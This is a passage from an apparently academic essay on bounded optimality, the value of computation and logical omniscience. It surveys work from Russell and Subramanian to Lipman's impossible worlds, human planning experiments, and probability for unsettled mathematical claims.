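For more complicated programs, finding the exact optimum is likely to be hard, and a small change in the hardware could make a different program the best. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker property, *asymptotic bounded optimality*, which ignores constant factors in speed, as complexity theory does. A program l has this property if there are a constant k and a level of complexity n₀ such that

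V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

for every rival program l′ and every n above n₀. Here V* is a program's value in the worst environment of complexity n, and kM is a version of the machine that runs k times faster. In other words, any disadvantage the program has is one that a faster machine would remove. They speed up the machine instead of giving the program more time because a program cannot ask the next letter to wait.

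With this allowance, the designer does not need to know when the deadline will come. If she can write a good program for any fixed time limit, she can have the machine run the program designed for 1 second, then the one for 2 seconds, then 4, 8, 16 and so on, and use the last answer it completes.

These runs finish after 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 seconds. The worst time for an interruption is just before a run finishes. If it comes just before 31 seconds, the machine has spent nearly 16 seconds on a run it cannot use. Its answer comes from the previous run, which was designed for 8 seconds, although nearly four times as long was available. In later runs, too, the unfinished run can take about half of the total time and the last completed run about half of the rest, so a machine that is four times faster makes up for the loss.

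On the faster machine, the letter sorter would use the quick network for the limits of 2 and 4 seconds and the slow one for the limit of 8. It would have the quick network's answer after 0.5 seconds and the slow network's after 2.5 seconds. No program on the original machine can produce these answers before 2 and 6 seconds respectively, so the doubling program does at least as well whatever the pattern of arrivals.

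Growth rates other than doubling give a larger loss factor. If each time limit is b times the one before, the same argument gives a factor of b²/(b − 1), which is 4 when b is 2 and 4.5 when b is 1.5 or 3. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) notes that no schedule can guarantee a factor below four, and that under very mild assumptions only doubling schedules achieve a factor of four.

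This does get the agent out of the regress. It no longer has to estimate the deadline or decide how much effort that estimate deserves, but it has to accept a known slowdown. Sometimes the slowdown is too great. A car is unsafe if it would need a computer four times faster to brake in time. The program also needs more help if there is no deadline and each second costs money, because it then has to know when to stop. In that case Russell and Subramanian give it a quality threshold at which to stop. This resembles satisficing, except that the designer has calculated the threshold from the cost of time.

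### The value of one more computation

A fixed sequence is not enough for chess, where the best line to examine next depends on what the program has found so far. In the 1980s Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a formula for such choices, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates. Let b be the agent's present beliefs about its options and c a computation it could run. The value of computation is

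VOC(c, b) = G(c, b) − A(b) − K(c, b).

A(b) is the expected utility of the option that looks best now. G(c, b) is the expected utility of the option the agent will eventually choose if it runs c and then continues to compute optimally. K(c, b) is the expected utility lost by doing all this computing. The agent should run the computation with the highest value, or act if none has a positive value.

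The difficult part is "continues in the best possible way", because it covers every computation the agent might run later. The usual approximation is to assume that the agent acts immediately after c, so that it only has to consider one step.

This approximation can make useful thinking look worthless. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) analyses such a case. In a dollar version of it, a program is choosing between two moves in a game, and winning is worth $1,000. Move A wins half the time. Move B wins either one-third or two-thirds of the time, and the program thought these equally likely until it simulated one game with B and lost. The chance that B wins two-thirds of the time is now one in three, so B's overall probability of winning is 4/9, and it is worth about $444, compared with $500 for A.

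Simulating just one more game can't improve the choice, so the one-step rule stops. If B loses again, A is still better. If B wins, the two results cancel out and B is worth $500, the same as A. But suppose the program simulates a game and, if B wins it, simulates another. B wins both with probability 4/9 × 1/2, or 2/9, and is then worth $556. This plan raises the average payoff by 2/9 of $55.56, or $12.35. It takes 13/9 games on average, so it is worthwhile if each simulated game costs less than about $8.55.

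At $5 a game, a program that applies the one-step rule from the very beginning always stops after one game and earns $523 on average after costs. If it instead continues until B is two wins ahead or two wins behind, it earns $532. That takes only 3.6 games on average, but there is no fixed limit, since each pair of games has a 4/9 chance of cancelling out. (The paper gives this chance as one in three, which does not fit its own probabilities.)

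Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule can stop too early but never continues when the best policy would stop. They also prove that the best policy eventually stops, and that the average number of computations it runs is at most the value of knowing everything divided by the penalty for one computation.

For some problems this makes the best policy easy to find. Suppose one option has a known chance of success and the other's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If a success is worth $1 and a simulation costs 1 cent, the best policy never runs more than 22 simulations, and a computer can find that policy quickly by going through the possible results.

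Most problems are less convenient, partly because the value of examining one option depends on the others. Suppose one option wins or loses $150 with equal probability, and another pays $25 or $175 with equal probability. The agent can learn the outcome of either option before choosing, for $20 each. If it can also walk away with nothing, it should examine the first option first. If it can instead take a sure $100, it should examine the second first. So no method that assigns each option a priority score based on that option alone can always pick the right computation.

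### How hard is it to think optimally?

Lin, Kolobov and colleagues (2015) studied this question in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* for agents that have to act while they plan, such as a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. At each step, the rover can either follow its current plan or wait and improve it. They combine the state of the world with the internal state of the planning program, so that thinking becomes one more action in a larger decision problem. Solving this larger problem takes at most polynomially longer than running the planner until it finishes.

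However, their method of setting up the larger problem may involve running the planner to the end, which would give the rover the finished plan before it had worked out whether planning was worthwhile. The proof also assumes that somebody knows in advance how the planner will proceed. Lin, Kolobov and colleagues add that the larger problem takes appreciably more computation to solve than the original one. The agent must therefore divide its time between planning and thinking about planning, which starts an infinite regress of problems that require more and more computation.

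Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* proves hardness results for problems with shorter descriptions. Dividing a limited amount of thinking time among several separate problems is NP-complete, and dividing it among several possible actions is NP-hard even if each action is extremely simple to evaluate. These results are compatible with the more encouraging theorem because that theorem measures difficulty against a complete list of the states that the world and the planner can be in, which can be exponentially longer than a description of the problem.

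Unless P equals NP, these results rule out an efficient general method for choosing computations perfectly, but a designer may not need one. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald show that the one-step assumption is untenable in general, but they still used it in a program for the board game Othello. The program soundly beat a standard search program while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions the same way, so the gain came from better choices about which positions to examine.

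Designers can also let a machine learn when to plan. In 2026, roboticists described a mobile robot that crosses a radioactive area, pausing to plan for longer in the safer parts so that it can cross the dangerous parts without stopping. A robot that learns such a policy beforehand does not have to solve the planning-about-planning problem during the crossing, though the policy may be far from optimal if the site is unlike those in its training.

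### Treating people as if somebody had designed them well

Psychologists also use this engineering idea to study people. In *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), Lieder and Griffiths propose understanding human thought as the optimal use of limited computational resources. The researcher describes the task, the mental operations available to a person and the resources each one uses, then derives the best procedure and compares it with what people do. The best procedure is again the one with the highest V(p) = U(p) − C(p). For planning, *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) defines C(p) as a fixed amount for each planning operation.

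Mental operations are hard to observe, so in 2022 the psychologist Frederick Callaway and his colleagues used a task in which mouse clicks stood in for them. Participants moved a spider three steps across a web of circles. Each circle was equally likely to add 5 points, add 10, subtract 5 or subtract 10. The amounts were hidden, but a participant could reveal one by clicking its circle and waiting three seconds. In the first experiment, people could click only circles next to the start or next to one they had already revealed.

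The spider has 17 possible positions, but the problem of choosing what to click has over four billion states, because the next click can depend on every amount revealed so far. The researchers computed the best clicking policy for a range of click costs. It resembled *best-first search*, which always extends the route that looks most promising. Depending on the cost, the best policy did this for between 75% and 100% of its clicks. Participants did it for 81.5% of theirs, compared with 51.7% for random clicking. They earned 4.94 points more per round than random clicking would have, and only 0.92 points less than the most they could have earned with the same number of clicks.

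The team then compared the best policy with random clicking, the one-step rule, and 48 combinations of standard search methods and rules of thumb for cutting a search short. They fitted each model to part of each person's data and checked how well it predicted the rest. Overall, the optimal model predicted people's clicks best. It was the best fit for 45 participants, while some version of best-first search was the best fit for 41 and another model for 9. Since best-first search is close to optimal in this task, the result doesn't show whether people adapt to the task or just prefer best-first search.

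A second experiment separated these explanations better. The best policy was to check the start of every path when the large gains and losses were all on the first circle, and to follow one path to the end before looking at another when they were all on the last. Participants adapted their search accordingly, which no single rule of thumb predicts. However, in a version where large amounts could be anywhere, a best-first rule that stops once one path is far enough ahead predicted people's clicks better than the optimal model.

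People also preferred to plan forwards. In a third experiment, where they could click anywhere and the amounts were equally variable everywhere, 92.4% of their clicks were on circles whose predecessor they had already revealed, compared with 75.5% for the optimal policy. This habit did little harm to their performance, but the model had not predicted it.

*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) points out that the result of every move in these experiments was certain, so it made sense to finish planning before moving. In a less predictable world, an unexpected event can make a long plan useless. The paper also notes that the model does not explain how people approximate the best policy. This gap matters because presumably no participant solved a problem with four billion states. The model is an as-if claim about people's procedures rather than their actions, and learning or evolution still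 has to do the computing.

Some evidence comes from other tasks. In *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2020) modelled people who plan when to plan, and found in two experiments that reaction times fitted the model. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025) applies the idea to an ordinary game and reports that players spend longer on a move when there is more to gain from thinking about it.

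### Can a suitable cost explain any behaviour?

Some critics of resource-rational analysis complain that the researcher now has to find the best procedure, which can be far harder than the participant's task. In many tasks nobody can find it exactly. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* deals with this by having a computer learn an approximation. Its algorithm puts the value of further thinking between the one-step value and the value of knowing everything. In the game with moves A and B, after the one lost simulation, the right figure lies between $0 and about $56 before costs. The researchers tested the resulting predictions on more than 2,300 people. But if people depart from an approximate optimum, the researchers cannot be sure whether the people or the approximation fell short.

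A more serious worry is that almost any behaviour is optimal for some set of costs. If someone clicks only once, the researcher can say that they find clicking very tiresome. If someone plans only forwards, the researcher can add a cost for planning backwards.

The best reply is to estimate the costs in one situation and use them to predict behaviour in another. Suppose a person declines a third click when it would gain 1 point on average, but makes it when it would gain 3. Her cost per click is then between 1 and 3 points. If she later refuses clicks that would each gain 5 points at the same delay, that is evidence against the model. Felso, in a dissertation on human planning, infers each person's costs from their clicks, including a cost for looking further into the future. An experiment that changes those costs then tests the method. Such tests limit the explanation only if the researcher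 does not add a new cost after each failure. The forward-planning habit is an awkward case, because Callaway's team improved their predictions considerably by adding it to the model afterwards.

Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, complains that the research method of resource-rational analysis is sometimes treated as a claim that people really are resource-rational. Lieder and Griffiths replied that they are offering a method. This answers the objection that people are not optimal, but it also means they can't treat a model that fits after several rounds of revision as evidence that people are rational. Some errors also look hard to explain as saved effort. When people lift two objects of equal weight but different sizes, the smaller one feels heavier, although they expected it to be lighter. Someone saving effort might adjust that expectation too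 little, but would be unlikely to overshoot in the opposite direction.

Finally, bounded optimality treats the machine as fixed, but people can change theirs. *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality* (2023) proposes that agents can modify some of their own cognitive limits, which then become part of what they optimise. For example, a shopper who does sums slowly can practise or buy a calculator. A designer can allow for this by including practice among the program's possible actions, as long as she knows what practice would achieve. A shopper without a designer has to use her current arithmetic skills to decide whether improving them is worth the effort.

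## Can knowledge and preference be modelled without logical omniscience?

A designer can compare whole programs without describing what an agent knows halfway through a calculation. But anyone who wants to predict what the agent will say or bet at that point needs such a description, and the usual models of knowledge can't provide one because in them the agent has always finished every calculation.

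The models belong to *epistemic logic*, the formal study of knowledge and belief, and follow an approach Hintikka set out in 1962. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* entry explains, an agent in such a model knows a statement if it is true in every world the agent considers possible given its current information. These worlds are consistent, like the states in decision theory.

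Solaki (2021), in *Logical Models for Bounded Reasoners*, uses an example with two cards. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and a player knows that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The first card shows A and the second shows 7. It follows that the first card has an even number on its back and that the second has no vowel on its back. In experiments, people draw the first kind of conclusion more reliably than the second.

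In the standard model, the player knows both conclusions as soon as she sees the cards, because no consistent world contains the premises without the conclusions. The omniscient agent knows the digit of √2 for the same reason. Solaki (2017), in *Steps out of Logical Omniscience*, applies this argument to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have worked on the conjecture since the eighteenth century. It is either true in every possible world or false in every one, so the player in the model knows whether it is true.

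In *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, a reprint of his 1975 essay, Hintikka (1989) calls the assumption of logical omniscience "obviously mistaken" and accepts that this seems to be a grave objection to his approach. He responds by adding impossible worlds.

### Three ways to let the player miss a conclusion

An *impossible world* for this player might be one in which the rule holds and the second card shows 7 but has a vowel on its back. If she cannot rule this world out, she does not know that the back has no vowel. The truth of a complicated statement in a possible world depends on the truth of its parts, whereas the modeller lists which statements are true in an impossible world. The list can therefore include the rule and the 7 without including what follows from them.

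Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed a different repair in the 1980s that keeps the possible worlds unchanged. They distinguished *implicit* knowledge, which the standard model describes, from *explicit* knowledge. The player knows a statement explicitly only if she knows it implicitly and is aware of it. The modeller lists the statements she is aware of, and leaves out "the second card has no vowel on its back". *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) is a recent contribution to this tradition.

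The difficulty is defining "aware". The player understands the rule, so she understands the words "vowel" and "card". If understanding a statement's words is enough for awareness, she is aware of the missing conclusion and therefore knows it explicitly. To keep her ignorant, the modeller has to say that she is aware of a statement only once she has thought of it or worked it out. That may be accurate, but then the list records where her reasoning stopped without explaining why.

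Solaki's own repair models the player's reasoning. It starts with impossible worlds and gives the player a set of inference rules. Each rule takes some time and memory to use, and the player has a limited amount of both. When she uses a rule, she adds its conclusion to each world she considers possible, and discards any world that already contains the conclusion's negation.

Suppose the player has 5 units of time and 4 of memory. Inferring "even" from "vowel" takes 1 unit of time and 2 of memory. Inferring "no vowel" from "not even" is harder and takes 3 units of time and 2 of memory.

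| Stage | Time left | Memory left | What she has worked out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She sees the cards | 5 | 4 | Neither conclusion |
| She reasons about the A | 4 | 2 | The first card has an even number |
| She reasons about the 7 | 1 | 0 | Also, the second card has no vowel |

At the last step she discards the world with a vowel behind the 7. The amounts of resources assigned to each step are only illustrative, because psychologists disagree about how to measure the difficulty of an inference. The model also seems wrong about human memory, because it permanently subtracts the memory used in each step, while people can usually reuse their working memory after finishing one.

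This repair at least explains why the player stops. But if she has only 3 units of time, she can reach either conclusion but not both, and the model doesn't determine which. If she has to think about which inference to make first, that thinking also takes time, and the regress of decision procedures recurs within the logic.

### Easy steps add up

A modeller who uses impossible worlds has to decide which ones the player may consider possible. Without a restriction, the player's knowledge can be any list of true statements, because the modeller can add a world in which exactly those statements are true. She might, for example, know that the first card shows A and the second shows 7 without knowing that the first card shows A. The model can't predict her answers because it would fit any she gave. In *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, Jago (2006) finds a similar problem with the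 philosopher Max Cresswell's approach, which can avoid its unwelcome results only by becoming a model of knowledge as a set of sentences.

The natural restriction, that the player always draws very easy conclusions, implies that the player draws difficult ones too. Suppose a world that contains some statements must also contain whatever follows from them in one simple step. It must then contain whatever follows from those conclusions in another simple step, and so on. Finding the 10,000th digit of √2 by hand takes an enormous number of steps, but each is as simple as adding two digits or carrying a 1, so a player who never misses an easy step already knows the digit. The philosopher Jens Christian Bjerring gave a formal version of this dilemma in 2013.

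Using a weaker logic inside each world doesn't help much, since a real person does not know everything that follows from her beliefs even in a weaker logic. Jago (2006), in *Imagine the Possibilities*, calls such attempts misguided and proposes a psychological notion of what is possible for an agent. He later suggested that the boundary is vague. Somewhere along the chain the player fails to draw an easy conclusion, but there is no definite step at which she fails, just as there is no single grain whose removal stops a heap from being a heap. This explains why it is hard to point to an easy step that a competent person misses, but a modeller can't use it to predict whether she will manage ten steps or ten thousand.

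The philosophers Marcello D'Agostino and Luciano Floridi measured an argument's difficulty by how many temporary assumptions it must make inside one another, rather than by its length. For example, someone who knows that it will rain or snow can assume rain and conclude that the match is off, then assume snow and conclude the same, so the match is off either way. They proposed a series of logics, each allowing more of these nested assumptions than the last. At each level, a computer can find all the consequences in polynomial time, so the agent no longer has to do something that may be infeasible. But the agent still follows chains of reasoning of any length at its own level.

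Others defend the standard model as a description of where reasoning would end up if it continued for long enough. Solaki replies that new information keeps interrupting people's reasoning, so there is no reason to think it ever settles into perfect rationality.

The dynamic model avoids the dilemma by redefining competence. In Solaki's account, if the player knows the premises of a rule, has the rule available and has enough time and memory to use it, then she knows the conclusion *after using it*. She need not already know the easy consequences of what she knows. Her chain of inferences ends when her time or memory runs out.

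However, this seems to me the wrong place to stop for a modeller who wants to know what the player will actually conclude. Thomason (2016), in *Remarks on the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, considers a program that factors a large number by guessing two primes at random. In one sense it "can" find the factors in a single step, yet the security of encrypted messages depends on nobody being able to find them. A player with ten possible inferences at each point has 100,000 possible series of five inferences. One that is within her budget may prove the conclusion she wants, but she may have no idea which one. A budget limits what she could come to know with perfect luck, but predicting what she will come to know also requires a description of how she searches.

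Thomason reviewed four approaches (lists of sentences, awareness, impossible worlds, and algorithms that compute the agent's answers) and concluded that none was adequate. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) describes the task more modestly, as balancing the idealisation in a model against the logical abilities of the agents it describes. On that view there may be no single correct repair, since the right balance can differ between a model of cryptographers and a model of shoppers. The modeller then needs evidence about what the people being modelled can do.

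### How far do people follow a chain?

In *Logical Omniscience at the Laboratory*, a University of Leicester discussion paper, Bayer and Renou (2008) measured this with a hat puzzle. Each of four players wears a red or white hat and can see only the other three hats. Everyone knows that at least one hat is red. In each round, all the players simultaneously announce that their own hat is red, that it is white, or that they cannot tell.

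A player who sees no red hats knows at once that hers is red. A player who sees one red hat has to wait a round. If her own hat were white, the player in the red hat would see no red hats and would say "red" immediately. If that player cannot tell, the waiting player's hat must be red too. Each further red hat a player sees adds another step to the reasoning.

With human opponents, a player might get the puzzle wrong only because she doubts that the others are reasoning correctly. Bayer and Renou therefore paired each participant with three computer players that always gave the logically correct answer, and told the participants so. The 249 participants were mostly university students in Adelaide. 129 of them attempted a single puzzle, and the rest attempted seven or fourteen and lost 2.50 Australian dollars for each mistake.

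| Steps needed | Correct, with computer players | Correct, with human players (Bayer and Chan) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.3% | 86.7% |
| 2 | 73.2% | 10.6% |
| 3 | 43.4% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 40.0% | not tested |

The last column comes from a related experiment by Bayer and Chan with three human players. The designs differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap suggests that much of what looks like poor reasoning in games is doubt about the other players.

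The small drop from three steps to four is more surprising. Of the people who had solved all the puzzles of up to two steps, 58% solved the three-step ones, while 80% of those who had solved everything up to three steps solved the four-step ones. We would not expect this increase if each step added the same difficulty. People who get through three steps have probably seen that the same argument repeats, and can apply it again with little extra effort. Participants also did better the second time through the puzzles, even when nobody told them whether their earlier answers were right.

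Bayer and Renou estimated that people manage between 2.2 and 2.7 steps on average, depending on the scoring method. Both methods assume that someone who can solve a puzzle can also solve all the easier ones. In the first run, only 61.7% of the results fitted that assumption, so the average describes what any one person can do only fairly loosely.

### Finding impossible worlds in an agent's choices

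An economist may not need to know how people reason about hats if their choices already reveal which conclusions they have missed. Lipman built his 1999 theory on this idea. He sees three problems with the simpler approach of adding impossible worlds to Savage's list of states and keeping the rest of Savage's theory.

One problem is the number of options the agent must compare. Suppose the agent can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits of √2 and is unsure of them all. Lipman counts at least 100,000 states, and allowing every combination of digits would take 10 to the power of 10,000. In Savage's theory, each possible way of assigning consequences to states is an option, and the agent ranks them all. A theory of limited reasoning would therefore require the agent to compare vastly more options than a theory that assumes logical omniscience.

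It is also unclear which impossible worlds a model should include, and the modeller has to justify states as strange as one in which 200 times 1 is not 200.

Lipman thinks the most important problem may be that Savage's theory relies on how the agent would choose after learning that the true state lies in some set of states. If the states include impossible worlds, the agent could learn that envelope *a* holds $10 more than *b*, *b* holds $10 more than *c*, and *c* holds $10 more than *a*. We could not expect the agent to have sensible preferences about the envelopes after learning this.

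Lipman avoids these problems by starting with information. In the standard theory, a piece of information is an *event*, the set of states in which it is true, so two logically equivalent statements are the same piece of information. Lipman treats them as separate sentences. For every consistent set of sentences, he takes as given how the agent would rank its options after reading them and doing whatever thinking it does. The options still specify consequences only in consistent states.

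In the box example, suppose the sure sum is $190. The agent reads the definition of the function on the board and prefers the $190. The experimenter then adds the line "f(1) = 200", and the agent switches to the box. The new line follows from the definition, so an omniscient agent would have ranked the options the same way before and after. From the switch, the modeller can infer that this agent had not drawn the conclusion, and can tell which impossible world to add.

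| World | True there | Box | Money | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible | The definition, and f(1) = 200 | $200 | $190 | 0.9 |
| Impossible | The definition only | $0 | $190 | 0.1 |

When only the definition is on the board, both worlds remain and the box is worth $180, as before, less than $190. The extra line is not true in the impossible world, so reading it removes that world and raises the box's value to $200. The agent behaves like an ordinary expected-utility maximiser that considers one impossible world.

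### When the representation exists

Lipman proves that such a representation exists only if the agent's choices satisfy two conditions. One is that, after the agent receives any given set of information, some utility function describes the agent's ranking of the options, unless the agent is indifferent between all of them.

The other condition, which Lipman calls consistency, concerns how the agent compares sets of sentences. The agent treats two sets as equivalent if they are logically equivalent and lead the agent to the same ranking. One set is *at least as informative* as another if the agent treats it as equivalent either to the other set or to the two sets combined. Consistency requires the "at least as informative" relation to be transitive. It also requires that one set be at least as informative as another exactly when it is at least as informative as each sentence in the other.

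These two conditions guarantee a representation if at least one of two others also holds. The first is that the available sentences include a contradiction. The second is that, once the agent recognises that its information settles which state holds, it judges options only by what they yield in that state, using a single utility scale with no gaps and no upper or lower limit. Lipman also assumes finitely many consistent states and finitely many different rankings.

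Consistency excludes an agent with a fixed amount of time to think. Suppose cards with even numbers win a prize, and the player has time for only one inference. If she sees an A, she works out that the number on the back is even, and if she sees an even number, she works out that the card wins. But if she sees only the A, she doesn't have time to work out that the card wins. Her information is therefore not transitive, and no representation of Lipman's kind exists for her. His agent can miss any number of conclusions, but if it recognises every step in a chain of inferences, it must follow the chain to the end. The same closure under easy steps causes trouble in logics of knowledge.

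A modeller also cannot infer the agent's beliefs from the representation, because different probabilities can produce the same behaviour. The table uses 0.9, but giving each world a probability of one half would produce the same behaviour as long as the box pays less than $180 in the impossible world. Lipman's proof gives equal probability to all the worlds that matter, then adjusts what the options pay in the impossible worlds to produce the required rankings. He places no restriction on those payments and suggests finding natural restrictions as future work.

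The box and a cheque for $200 pay the same in the example's only consistent state, so they are still a single option in Lipman's framework. To represent an agent that accepts the cheque but refuses the box, the modeller has to include a consistent state in which the two pay differently, perhaps one in which the cheque bounces. The box can then pay nothing in an impossible world where the cheque still pays $200.

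Impossible worlds can appear even in a model of an agent who makes no logical mistakes. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions, and an agent values a $100 bet on red at $30 and a $100 bet on black at $30. Ordinarily the agent's probabilities for red and black would have to add up to 1, so an agent who values bets at their average payoff should value the two together at $100. The modeller can fit the lower values by assigning a probability of 0.3 to red, 0.3 to black, and 0.4 to an incomplete world in which neither statement is true and both bets pay nothing. This extra world reflects the agent's caution about the unknown odds rather than a missed conclusion. Lipman shows that such worlds can represent agents who recognise every logical equivalence but violate Savage's other axioms.

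Still, the theory can describe behaviour that the standard one cannot. In Lipman's example, an insurance contract might give a worker the same income in every consistent state, but through a formula too complicated for her to follow. Her income then varies across the worlds she considers, so she may prefer a simpler contract that insures her less well.

### Does the regress disappear?

The usual objection to models of costly thinking is that they give the agent a harder problem to solve. Lipman replies that this objection is "moot" for his 1999 theory because the expected-utility calculation is only the modeller's description of what the agent manages to do, so nobody has to explain how the agent carries it out. In his 1991 theorem, by contrast, he kept the levels of the regress and found a point where they settle.

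The reply works for the agent, but less well for an economist who wants to use the model. The theorem starts from the agent's rankings after every consistent set of information, and Lipman doubts that anyone could observe enough of these to test it conclusively. In practice the economist has to guess at the impossible worlds. If she guesses by asking which calculations the agent would find worth doing, she needs an account of how well the agent judges that, and so she faces the regress herself.

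Lipman suggested that an economist might instead infer the cost of computing from behaviour. An agent should compute more when more is at stake, so it should distinguish more states when the options differ by thousands of dollars than when they differ by cents. In a related 2022 article on cost-benefit analysis in reasoning, the economists Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta asked when a modeller can describe someone's decision to keep thinking as a comparison between the value of another step and its cost. They found that fairly weak conditions are enough. Under stronger conditions, the value takes a more specific form, such as the value of the information the step might provide.

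For example, if someone rechecks a sum when a mistake would cost $10 but not when it would cost $2, the modeller can find a cost of checking that fits. The person does not have to know that cost or compare it with anything, so the description creates no further decision about how to decide. Behaviour can also contradict the description. Alaoui and Penta point to people who choke under pressure and reason less well when the stakes rise, which does not fit a cost that stays the same while the benefit grows. Their representation is therefore more useful than the claim that every stopping point is optimal for some cost.

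But the value in such a representation is only whatever fits the person's behaviour. Someone who always overestimates what another minute of thought will achieve can satisfy the conditions. The participants who worked too long on Murawski and Bossaerts's knapsack problems might be such people. A modeller who wants to say that they stopped too late has to compare the fitted value with what further thought would actually have gained them, which requires knowing something about their methods.

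Leaving out the method also makes it harder to help anyone. Suppose two people refuse the box but change their minds when the experimenter writes "f(1) = 200" on the board. One cannot extract a square root and needs a calculator. The other can, but did not think the prize was worth an hour's work and might do it for a larger one. Their rankings in the original experiment are the same, so Lipman's theory represents them identically.

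A similar problem arises if the experimenter replaces the √2 on the board with √3. An economist who knew that the agent computes digits with pencil and paper for up to ten minutes could make a good guess about what it will do. But one who has only the representation of its earlier choices has no impossible worlds for √3, and no probabilities for them, until she has watched the agent choose again. To predict that choice, she would need a theory of how confident the agent will be in a mathematical claim it has not yet settled.

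## What probability should an agent give to an unsettled mathematical claim?

The laws of probability do not allow an agent to give a probability of 0.1 to the claim that the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1, even if it thinks all ten digits equally likely. Lipman's box is worth $180 to such an agent because it gives the claim that probability. The laws require that if A implies B, the agent gives B at least as high a probability as A. Every statement implies a theorem such as "the digit is not 1", so the agent must be as sure of the theorem as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

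*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) uses the term *logical uncertainty* for doubt about mathematical claims, such as the value of a distant digit of pi. An agent has to look at a hidden coin to learn how it landed, but it can work out the digit just by thinking. Probability theory explains how an agent should change its beliefs when it observes something new, but not when it only reasons further.

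The standard argument for the laws of probability makes the conflict worse. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to whoever accepts it, and an agent is *coherent* if nobody can make one against it. Suppose the agent will sell, for 90 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is not 1. A bookie with a calculator can buy the ticket and be certain of making 10 cents. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that the bookie only has to know one logical fact that the agent doesn't. By this test, only a logically omniscient agent is coherent.

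### Bets that pay when somebody finds out

Hacking answered Savage's challenge by changing the bets. In his version, a bet on a mathematical claim pays only when the people betting find out whether the claim is true. He also counted a claim as possible for a person if she does not know that it is false. Someone who has not worked out the digit can then reasonably sell the 90-cent ticket, and a logical truth can have a probability below 1 for her until she learns that it is true.

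Suppose an agent gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.6, and then proves that A implies B. Hacking's theory permits this pair of probabilities before the proof but not after it. The agent could raise B to 0.9, lower A to 0.6, or move both to 0.75, and the theory does not specify which.

Hacking's rules are also too permissive before the agent has settled a claim. Someone who is 99% sure, for no reason, that a distant digit of π is 7 breaks none of them until she computes the digit. Garrabrant and colleagues make this general complaint about proposals that relax the law until the agent finds a proof, since the agent still needs probabilities for connections it suspects but has not proved.

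In 1983 Daniel Garber addressed a version of this problem from the philosophy of science. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity explains it. Learning about the orbit cannot have raised anyone's confidence in the new theory, because the orbit was already known. People learned instead that the theory implies the orbit, which an omniscient agent would have known already. Garber proposed treating "the theory implies the orbit" as a simple sentence with its own probability. His agent still sees every consequence of how sentences combine through "and", "or" and "not". Even this is demanding, because an efficient general method for finding those consequences would show that P equals NP.

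Haim Gaifman limited the demand further in 2004. His agent assigns probabilities to a finite list of sentences, and these probabilities must respect only the logical relations that can be deduced using sentences on the list. An agent that has never considered the intermediate steps of a long proof can therefore doubt its conclusion. But adding a sentence to the list may force the agent to revise the probabilities of the others, and Gaifman's condition does not determine how.

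### Replacing the digit, leaving it out, or paying for the mistake

In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) ask how a person could represent uncertainty in a way that lets them learn just by thinking or computing. They compare two existing replies to Savage with one of their own.

One reply replaces the mathematical quantity with a random one. I. J. Good imagined a "statistician's stooge", an assistant who withholds some information from the statistician. Suppose she wants to assign probabilities to the possible values of the sixth decimal of π, which is in fact 2. The stooge scatters random points over a square and reports what fraction fall inside a quarter-circle drawn in it, without mentioning circles. That fraction tends towards π/4. The statistician treats four times the long-run fraction as an unknown physical quantity and updates her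 opinion of it by Bayes' theorem, as she would for the bias of a coin.

This is coherent but very slow. With n points, the typical error in the estimate of π is about 1.64/√n. After a million points the error is about 0.0016, so the estimate gives almost no information about the sixth decimal. Getting that decimal right about 96% of the time takes roughly 70 trillion points, whereas seven terms of a formula published in 1706 determine it with certainty.

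Seidenfeld and colleagues object that the method violates the principle of total evidence, which requires people to use everything they know. The statistician has to forget that the unknown quantity is π. Once she remembers, every possible state gives the same sixth decimal, and the only coherent probabilities are again 0 and 1.

The second reply relaxes the rules about which claims a person must assess. Standard probability theory requires anyone who assesses two claims to assess their combinations too, and so on. Bruno de Finetti's version lets people set prices only for the bets they choose. Hacking, Garber and Gaifman all take roughly this approach. But a person who sets no price for a bet on a claim has no probability for it, and if she does set one, de Finetti's rules allow only one coherent price for a mathematical constant, which is its true value. Thinking also consists largely of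 considering new claims, so a person whose opinions are coherent only because she has assessed few claims may lose that coherence as soon as she begins to calculate.

Seidenfeld and colleagues propose accepting some incoherence and measuring it. An agent's *rate of incoherence* is the sure loss that a bookie can impose on her, divided by a measure of the size of the bets. Suppose she will sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the sixth decimal of π is 2. She is certain to lose 90 cents for each dollar she promises to pay. If she works out that the digit is even and raises her price to 20 cents, the sure loss falls to 80 cents. This drop measures how much her reasoning has improved her opinions, and neither of the other replies provides such a measure.

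The measure is difficult to use as a guide because the agent can't calculate her own rate without knowing the digit. An honest attempt to work out the digit doesn't always lower the rate either. A rough estimate of 3.141590 for π would lead her to cut the price of the correct ticket, which would increase her sure loss.

### A market for theorems

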